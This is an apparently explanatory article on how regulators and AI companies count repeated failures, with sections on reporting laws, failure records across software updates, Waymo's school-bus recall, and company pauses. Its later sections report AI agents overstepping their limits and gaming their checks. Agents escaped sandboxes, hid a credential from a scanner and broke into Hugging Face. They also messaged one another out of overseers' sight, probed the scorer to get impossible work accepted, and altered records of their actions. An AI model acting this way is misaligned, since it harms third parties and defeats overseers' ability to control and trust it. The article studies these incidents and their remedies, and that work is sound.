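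### Four ways to miss an incident

From the test and the wording of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause regulators to miss incidents.

*Judging incidents one at a time* matters most for repeated failures. Gomez and colleagues found no rule in SB 53 for adding incidents together. Part of the law's definition of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". Suppose a fault in one model killed one patient at each of 60 hospitals. The deaths would exceed the threshold if they counted as one incident, but not if they counted as 60. Whether the harm is catastrophic under the law could therefore depend on the answers to Sidhu and colleagues' open questions about counting, which include when an incident begins and ends.

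The AI Act mentions risks that spread "at scale", but Gomez and colleagues find that the Act has no working method for detecting patterns. Their criticism applies less to the Code of Practice, whose signatories must report patterns once a serious incident has occurred.

The second pattern is *waiting for confirmed harm*. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn what that person did next. SB 53's clause on stolen weights has the same problem because it applies only if the theft results in harm. (The version Gomez and colleagues quote includes property damage, while the one Sidhu and colleagues quote is limited to death and injury.) The World Health Organization avoids this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would use such triggers when there is little time to intervene, the likely harm is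 severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. Few of the hospital's failures would meet these conditions, so ordinary failures would still need to be counted.

Current laws also set thresholds that nobody can apply in practice. The AI Act refers to "serious harm" to health but gives developers no way to measure it. SB 53 has clear numbers, but they are so high that a breach affecting 10,000 people could fall below them.

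The last pattern is *treating a continuing harm as a series of events*, even though some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the presence of such users triggered a review, the review would never end, but if it didn't, the law would not cover the harm to them.

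### Monitoring harm against a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators respond to changes in a continuing harm. Banks do something similar with fraud. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the proposal has three steps:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different companies mean the same thing.
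2. Developers measure these harms continuously, rather than in occasional research reports.
3. Regulators set tolerances. A developer has to report a sudden rise above the usual level, a sustained increase, or a figure that crosses a fixed limit.

The figures for ChatGPT imply about 700 million weekly users. If the regulator set the tolerance at 0.08 per cent, the developer would report when the affected group grew by about 70,000 people. If the developer checked every user and the cases were independent, chance alone would rarely move the weekly count by more than about 1,500, far too few to trigger a report. A change in the software that detects the signs would be a more likely cause of a false alarm. Regulators would need to know about such changes, just as they would if the hospital's clerks started reporting more errors.

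With so many users, even a tiny increase would be statistically significant, so the regulator cannot set the tolerance by statistics alone and must decide how much harm is acceptable. A limit based only on the usual level could also make the current level look normal, even if 500,000 people is already too many. The fixed limit in the third step is therefore essential, and someone other than the developer should set it. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed categories and continuous data, developers will in effect choose their own baselines.

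The approach would also suit the hospital's system. Some misfilings are inevitable, a single one proves little, and a doctor could estimate the error rate from a monthly sample. But a tolerance cannot detect a rare failure with terrible consequences, because there would be too few cases to establish a usual level.

### What the reporting proposals recommend

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, reviews 11 US reporting systems in areas such as medicines, aviation and cybersecurity. They recommend requiring AI developers to report only a narrow set of very serious events at first, and letting anyone report less serious ones voluntarily. The US Food and Drug Administration started one of its monitoring programmes in a similar way and expanded it later. Gailmard and colleagues mainly worry that a broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with trivial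 reports.

They would also protect from punishment companies that report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. They acknowledge that officials would need exposure figures to interpret the reports.

Wei and Heim studied nine industries and distinguished two purposes of reporting: learning from failures and holding companies accountable. One reporting system rarely serves both well, because people who expect a fine are less willing to describe their mistakes. The US aviation regulator solved this by having NASA collect voluntary reports. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The programme has received more than two million reports.

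When the railways copied this voluntary aviation programme, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that it would work for AI, where companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They also point out that aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

### Should repetition trigger a report?

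A law that covers only serious harm misses most failures. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. Harmless incidents can reveal the same fault before anyone gets hurt. AI developers are usually the only people who can see them across many customers, but Gomez and colleagues argue that developers have the least incentive to report them. This is a problem for Gailmard and colleagues' proposal, because a pattern of harmless failures would probably fall into its voluntary part.

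The reporting burden depends on whether the law requires a report for each failure or only when the count gets too high. A system that normally fails twice a month would generate about 24 reports a year. If the developer had to report only months with six or more failures, the developer would file one report every five years on average, as long as the system got no worse. The AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to collect performance data, so the extra work would mainly be agreeing on what counts as the same failure and over how much use to count it.

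The risk of discouraging reports is more serious. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns companies that authorities often take further action after receiving reports of serious incidents. According to Wei and Heim, companies that fear lawsuits sometimes deliberately keep fewer records. A repetition trigger could give them another reason to do so.

The railways' experience suggests that voluntary reporting would not solve this, but mandatory reporting can work. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average. They also cite a loophole that companies exploited. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

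A repetition trigger seems worth having if it leads to a search for a common cause. The law could forbid fines based on the number of failures and reserve them for developers that hide failures or stop recording them. Hospitals could also report to a body that can't punish anyone, as pilots do to NASA. That body could remove the names of the hospital and the clerk, but it would have to keep the name and version of the AI system to recognize when forty hospitals had reported the same error.

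The EU could act before changing the law, through the guidance and template for developers' monitoring plans that the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. The template could ask each developer to state how it groups failures, the amount of use over which it counts them, and how many would lead it to investigate. Because these plans are part of a system's technical documentation, authorities could check whether a developer had followed its own rule. The EU would have to amend the Act to make developers report when failures reach the number they set, because guidance cannot create a new reporting duty.

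## Whether the failure record carries over after an update

If the count restarted with each version, a developer required to investigate after four failures could avoid reaching four by releasing a new version every week. The hospital's four misfilings would not trigger an investigation, because each came from a different version.

A regulator can choose among three rules for the record of an updated system:

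1. The record starts again, and the failures of earlier versions no longer count.
2. The record carries over in full, so an earlier failure counts as much as a new one.
3. The record carries over at a discount, and the developer has to justify the size of the discount.

### Starting again, carrying over or discounting

There is a reasonable case for restarting the failure count after an update. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended, so the new version may be a different system, and it seems unfair to count the old version's failures against it. If the developer has found the cause of a failure and a test confirms the fix, that failure can safely be dropped from the count.

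But a developer who does not know the cause cannot show that the update removed it. The update may have changed thousands of things but not the relevant one. At the hospital, the error appeared in the first version and was still there eight updates later, which suggests that its cause is something the updates don't touch, such as the scanner. Only someone who looks at all the versions together can notice this pattern.

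If an update clears a system's record of failures, it should also clear its record of successes. A new version that is different enough to make the old failures irrelevant also makes it irrelevant that the old version sorted thousands of letters correctly. The hospital would have an untested system and should monitor it as closely as any other new system. Developers would probably ask to clear the record less often if this were the rule.

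Carrying the record over in full avoids these problems, provided that the regulator also carries over the number of tasks performed. Four errors in 400 urgent letters then become four in 800 if the next 400 contain no errors. However, this rule gives no credit for a correction that works. Letting failures expire helps, but expiry should depend on use rather than time, because a year without use provides no evidence that the fault is fixed. A regulator could, for example, drop a failure from the record after 30,000 later tasks without a recurrence.

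The discount rule credits a fix sooner by giving corrected failures less weight, as in the earlier calculation of future failure rates. To justify a discount, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same inputs. If errors fall from 30 to three, as in the earlier 1,500-run example, the true reduction could still be as low as about 72 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A cautious regulator would then count each old failure as 0.28 of a failure, so the hospital's four would count as 1.1.

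This is the best of the three rules, because the discount depends on what the developer can demonstrate. If the developer can neither name the cause nor reproduce the error, it has nothing to measure, so the discount is zero and the failure carries over in full. A return to an earlier version is a special case. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, the relevant record was the one the restored version already had.

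### How much failure-free use is enough

A developer might argue that it doesn't need to know the cause if the new version simply runs without failing. That can work, but it takes a lot of use. If a system fails at a rate of *p* per task, and failures are independent, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the developer needs a run of *n* tasks without a failure, long enough that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*np*) to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

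| Tasks without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that a system failing once in 10,000 tasks gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

A version that the developer replaces after 5,000 tasks never reaches 30,000. If the update corrected nothing and the version still fails once in 10,000 tasks, it has a 61 per cent chance of completing all 5,000 without a failure. A developer that replaced every version this early could truthfully report that most of them had no failures.

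Triggers also stop working if the failure count restarts with each version. Suppose a regulator reviews any version with three or more failures. Each version of this system has an expected 0.5 failures and only a 1.4 per cent chance of three or more, so the regulator would review about one version in 70, after about 35 failures in total.

The hospital has even less evidence. Its system sorts about 44 urgent letters a week. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 letters without an error, or nearly seven weeks, but the developer replaces the version after one week.

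Testing before release can shorten the wait, since a developer can run 30,000 old letters through the system much faster than the hospital receives new ones. But someone must know the correct label for each letter, and the test must include the conditions that cause the failure. If the system fails when a letter's second page is missing, testing it on 30,000 complete letters won't show whether that failure has been fixed.

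### When versions can share their evidence

If six successive versions each handle 5,000 tasks without a failure, their combined record is 30,000 tasks without a failure. Pooling the records is justified if the versions did the same kind of work, people looked for failures equally hard throughout, and the updates are unlikely to have changed the failure rate. Retraining the model might interrupt the count, but changing the interface's colour scheme should not.

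Pooling misleads when one version is worse than the others. Suppose the first five versions have no failures and the sixth has six. The pooled rate is 2 in 10,000, which may look acceptable, but the sixth version's own rate is 12 in 10,000. If all the versions were equally reliable, the chance of all six failures occurring in the last one would be about 1 in 47,000, so the last update almost certainly broke something.

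The hospital should therefore calculate both figures. The pooled count can reveal a failure that persists at a low rate across versions, and the count for the current version can reveal a sudden deterioration. Detecting either problem requires a record of which version was running at each failure.

### What existing rules require of an update

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the developer did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the developer set out in advance in its technical documentation do not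 count as substantial.

Past failures aren't part of this definition, so an update to a system with forty unexplained failures needs no more permission than an update to a system with none. The failures matter only indirectly, through the monitoring data that developers must use when they assess risks. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, developers carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

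The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices get future changes authorised in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. For AI devices, the plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the criteria that each change must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

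The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan of this kind.

Under such a plan, past failures affect whether an update is permitted only if the test protocol includes them. The FDA could require this, for example by making every new version pass a test on the inputs that earlier versions got wrong. But the plans suit changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance, and nobody can describe the fix for a failure whose cause is unknown. That fix may well need a new application.

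UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to vehicles in the countries that apply it, which include the EU's members but not the United States. Manufacturers need a certified system that tracks the software on each vehicle and checks, before release, whether an update affects safety or anything the authorities approved. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. The regulation sets no number of past failures that would block or delay an update, but the version records it requires still help investigators match each failure to the software that was running.

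### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis in the US drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off and had their red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Waymo updated the software, but the violations continued, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had to decide what the update had achieved.

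NHTSA can investigate a possible defect after a single report, since it has no minimum number, according to an archived NHTSA web page from 2013. Most investigations start with a *preliminary evaluation*, which NHTSA aims to finish in four months. The evaluation can end in closure, a recall or an *engineering analysis*, a detailed technical study that NHTSA aims to finish in 12 months.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo on 17 October 2025, based on one incident it had found in a news report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it, close to children who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

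Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it submitted in December. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

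Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and by 17 November it had updated every affected car. The new software prioritised staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. It also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which makes it harder to tell what effect each change had.

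In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lawyers for the Austin school district (Austin ISD) in Texas counted 19 violations by Waymo since the start of the school year. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school.

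Those five violations did not prove that the correction had failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. Four days after the district's letter, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

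The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had already updated them all, so none had to go to a garage, but US law still required the filing. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, about an earlier case, explains that a manufacturer must report a safety defect even if it has already corrected it. An update therefore can't erase a defect from the public record, and the regulator has a specific claim to check later.

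### The violations after the correction

By mid-January 2026, Austin's count of violations had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more than when the district sent its letter, which put the earlier average at 1.5 a week. If that period included about five weeks of school, the earlier rate would have produced between seven and eight more violations. Even if the rate had not changed, there would have been a 24 per cent chance of five or fewer, so the figures don't show whether the correction helped.

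One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

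The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, since the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. Still, the incident suggests that Waymo could have been right about its software without having solved the problem. The violation on 12 January belongs to a new series if Waymo counts failures by cause, but it is the latest in a long series if the school district counts them by symptom.

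The counts from 2025 differ for a similar reason. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all issued between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The 20 August release cannot have caused any of those nine violations that happened before it.

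NHTSA investigated Waymo's driving system across software releases. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers every vehicle with the fifth-generation system and any incident in which one passed a school bus that was loading or unloading. NHTSA asked for the software version at each incident, the causes, all related changes since March 2020 and any that Waymo might introduce in the following 120 days. It also asked how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. An AI regulator could use almost the same request, because it groups failures by symptom, tracks them across versions and measures how often the system faced the situation in which it failed.

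A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers has to account for how often each meets a school bus. Austin's school buses recorded thousands of violations that year, mostly by human drivers. A school police officer told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Waymo's cars kept repeating the offence, but they also meet far more buses than any one person does. The company claims its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week across the country.

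On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The agency wants to find out what caused those later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate.

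"Most" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the correction was much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the ten weeks before it and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had halved. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't compare the actual rates. The incidents do show that the correction didn't end the violations.

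Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and an incident does not always lead to a citation. The recall query was still open on 20 November 2026 and may lead to a new or expanded recall.

More than a year after opening the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA closed it in favour of the query. Such delays are common. Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations* reports that 33 of 35 investigations in a government audit missed their deadlines. But NHTSA kept the evaluation open after the recall, which let it add the later incidents to the same file.

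NHTSA had treated Waymo differently the year before. Asianet Newsable's *US Regulator Closes Probe Into Waymo Vehicles* (2025) describes an evaluation the agency opened in May 2024, partly because of reports that Waymo's cars had entered construction zones. The agency identified 367 incidents and closed the case in July 2025 after two recalls, one concerning a collision with a utility pole and the other concerning barriers such as chains and gates.

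Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones again in 2026. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that between early April and mid-June, Waymo identified more than a dozen incidents in which its cars drove past signs closing a ramp or into freeway construction zones. This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June.

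In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo also filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a fix. The 2024 and 2026 incidents may be unrelated, but if the investigation had stayed open, the same investigators could have compared them, and would have seen nine days as a very short time between an update and a return to service.

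### When a supplier changes the model

Waymo owns all the affected cars and controls their software, so it can find out which version each one was running. The hospital's developer may have much less control. Many companies build their products on a language model rented from a larger company, which may replace the model for reasons unrelated to the product.

A change of this kind is no reason to give the earlier failures less weight, because nobody designed it to correct the misfilings. It also weakens the old evidence that the system works, since the new model has not yet sorted any of the hospital's letters. The hospital should carry over the unexplained failures and increase its checks until the new model has its own record.

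The developer first has to know that the model has changed. A contract can require the supplier to give notice and let the developer stay on a fixed version until the supplier retires it. The developer can also rerun a fixed set of old letters every day, many times each, and look for a shift in the results. With notice, it can run both models side by side for a few weeks and ask a clerk to read every letter on which they disagree. This catches errors that only one model makes, but not errors that both make, such as one caused by a missing page.

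Article 25 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs. That agreement could include notice of every change to the model. Without notice, the developer may not realise that its system has undergone a substantial modification. The hospital is not a party to that agreement, so it needs its own contract with the developer to ensure that it is also told of changes.

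### Whether a lasting record discourages safety updates

If old failures stay on the record after an update, a developer might see less reason to release one. A delay could be dangerous, for example if the update closes a security hole.

Keeping the failure record after an update does not by itself discourage developers from updating, because the old failures count either way and an update that works prevents new ones. Resetting the record creates a worse incentive, because any update clears the count, even one that changes only the wording on a button. Giving old failures less weight after a tested correction rewards the updates that a regulator should want.

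The objection is stronger when a bad record makes it harder to get permission to update. Waymo took 18 days from deciding on its correction to installing it on every affected car. If it had needed to wait until NHTSA's preliminary evaluation ended, the cars would have kept the faulty software about a year longer. A regulator should let a developer release a correction quickly, and should then use the failure record to decide how closely to watch the updated system.

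Developers still have some reason not to announce a correction. The announcement invites people to check whether the correction worked, and if the failure recurs, the developer may look worse than one that promised nothing. Regulators can make announcing a correction less risky by responding to a failed one with a wider investigation instead of a fine. They should also require an investigation when a developer leaves a known failure uncorrected, so that doing nothing isn't easier.

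At the hospital, the developer could release a correction as soon as it had one, but the clerk would keep rereading the letters labelled "routine" until the system had labelled about 300 urgent letters in a row correctly, however many versions that took.

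## How AI companies tighten their own oversight

A company does not need a regulator to set itself a rule like the hospital's 300 letters. Google's engineers use an *error budget*, the amount of failure a service may produce before its team has to stop releasing changes. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, writes out such a policy for an imaginary online game. The game's target is to handle 99.9 per cent of requests correctly, so if it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. The policy has three main rules:

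- If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all releases, except emergency and security fixes, until the service is back within its target.
- If one incident uses more than 20 per cent of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem with at least one top-priority action to address the root cause.
- If one class of outage uses more than 20 per cent of the budget over a quarter, fixing it becomes a top priority for the next quarter.

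The third rule applies when failures repeat. Thurgood does not define what counts as a class of outage, so a team could group outages that look alike before anyone knows their cause.

Suppose the hospital set a target of 98 per cent for urgent letters. It sorts about 178 of them every four weeks, so its budget would be 3.6 errors. The three misfilings in the first four weeks would almost exhaust that budget but would not halt the developer's weekly releases. The first misfiling would already require a postmortem, because it would use 28 per cent of the budget. Over the quarter, the four misfilings would use about 35 per cent of the quarter's budget, and the third rule would apply too.

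The policy's main weakness is that releases can resume even if nobody knows what caused the errors. If the game produces 1,500 errors one afternoon and none afterwards, that afternoon drops out of the count four weeks later and the halt ends. The NRC prevents this by keeping a finding open until a plant passes an inspection. Thurgood's policy has no such rule, and it doesn't cover a team that looks for the root cause and cannot find it. It also counts every error equally, which is more suitable for a game than for a hospital.

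A release halt makes sense when releases cause most failures, and Thurgood attributes roughly 70 per cent of failures to them. Google Cloud (2018) describes a halt as a last resort for teams whose other repairs have not made a service reliable enough. At the hospital, a halt would keep the failing version in place long enough for someone to study it, but it would not remove the error, which has already persisted through eight updates.

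### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model after several incidents, because of the kind of failures involved and without waiting for a set number. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and was in limited internal use. Staff saw behaviour that the company's tests had not covered. In one case the model got around the restrictions of its *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and published its results on a public website. In another it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

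OpenAI investigated the failures itself and found part of the cause. Its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, and training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. Persistence also contributed, because this model kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models had given up. But persistence also makes the model useful, so OpenAI could not simply remove it.

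OpenAI restored limited access after adding a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session. Staff tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed actions to be low severity.

One of those was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out. JPL would have rated the command by what it could have done, and so might have rated it higher. Still, the monitor does not depend on a guess about the cause, so it was a better basis for resuming than repairing the sandbox alone.

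OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access had resumed several weeks earlier. That same day, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI's monitoring did not fully cover.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

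OpenAI's technical report on the breach, published in August, lists earlier signs of the same behaviour.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training and exchanged messages through a shared software service | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
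| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' access and closed the known routes |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet through a different flaw, then broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated new alerts, stopped the test and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

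The corrections in early July addressed the proximate cause, a set of flaws in the shared service, but not the agents' tendency to look for a way out. One day after the tests resumed, the agents found another way out. The Comet's modifications also left the underlying cause unaddressed.

If OpenAI had counted these events by symptom, it would have seen that agents had repeatedly tried to leave their sandboxes since May, and that the long-running model had done so too. Counting by the flaw involved would have shown several separate problems. A rule to stop testing after a second escape would probably have applied before 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

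The company also failed to share information internally. The staff who handled the June alert had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or understand its significance.

### Who established the cause

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if they could work for longer.

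OpenAI traced the habit to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Some agents had earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways the company had not intended, a problem known as *reward hacking*. During one of the training runs used to create the main model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often.

This explanation meets much of the standard for an explained failure. It predicts that the behaviour will be more common on impossible tasks, and OpenAI tested one correction by giving a model the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. In some tests, the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. The role of training is less certain, because the behaviour becoming more common during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. A stronger test would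 be to remove the tasks that rewarded cheating, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

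OpenAI's report describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept work on impossible tasks. The motive matters because hiding the solutions better might stop agents from stealing answers but would do little about agents that want to deceive the scorer.

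OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the planned remedies would work. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They note one removal, about how the company had trained and used that model.

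The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. Agents based on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found altered records of agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though all the cases they saw were small experiments.

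OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice. The extra data led to substantial revisions, so two days would have produced a much poorer account.

METR had asked for far more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. Ideally, they could also test what happens when developers leave out parts of that data. At OpenAI, the team got transcripts and interviews with nine researchers, which was enough to describe the behaviour but not to establish where it came from.

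### How OpenAI resumed training

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wanted to secure its research systems, extend its monitoring and gather more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

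OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Neither post gives a threshold that an outsider could use to check whether the company had enough evidence.

The most relevant published test used tasks like those in the breach, with tempting opportunities to attack other systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without product safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra, OpenAI's next model, attempted none. The difference is large, but zero attempts in, say, 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. Astra did not take part in the breach, but another internal model from the same family broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. It would be sensible to count at least part of that model's record against Astra when deciding how closely to watch it.

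Besides the breach, the other reason for the slowdown was a trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its safeguards to what its models can do. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not know about. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

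Neither condition depends on how often a model has misbehaved or whether anyone can explain it. A less capable model could escape its sandbox every week without meeting either one. In August, OpenAI acknowledged it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

The company did use the capability trigger cautiously. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI added monitoring on that basis and confirmed the rating only on 1 September. The same reasoning would work for unexplained failures, with a company adding oversight when it cannot rule out a serious recurrence.

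One of OpenAI's new rules comes close to this. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would let them keep it running only if they could show that nothing was wrong.

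OpenAI estimates that the monitoring required by the rule adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The published rule also treats each alarm separately, so if staff dismiss ten similar alarms as false, it does not require anyone to review them together. OpenAI's August post does not specify what evidence would end a pause.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had already imposed something like an error-budget halt in April. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with its training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks. Staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them, and some environments rewarded cheating. Anthropic had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is really doing.

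For about a month, the company froze all changes to the environments in use, and it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults. An environment that needed fixing could return only after a new certification. This exit condition is better than the one in Thurgood's policy because it requires a correction and a check as well as the passing of time.

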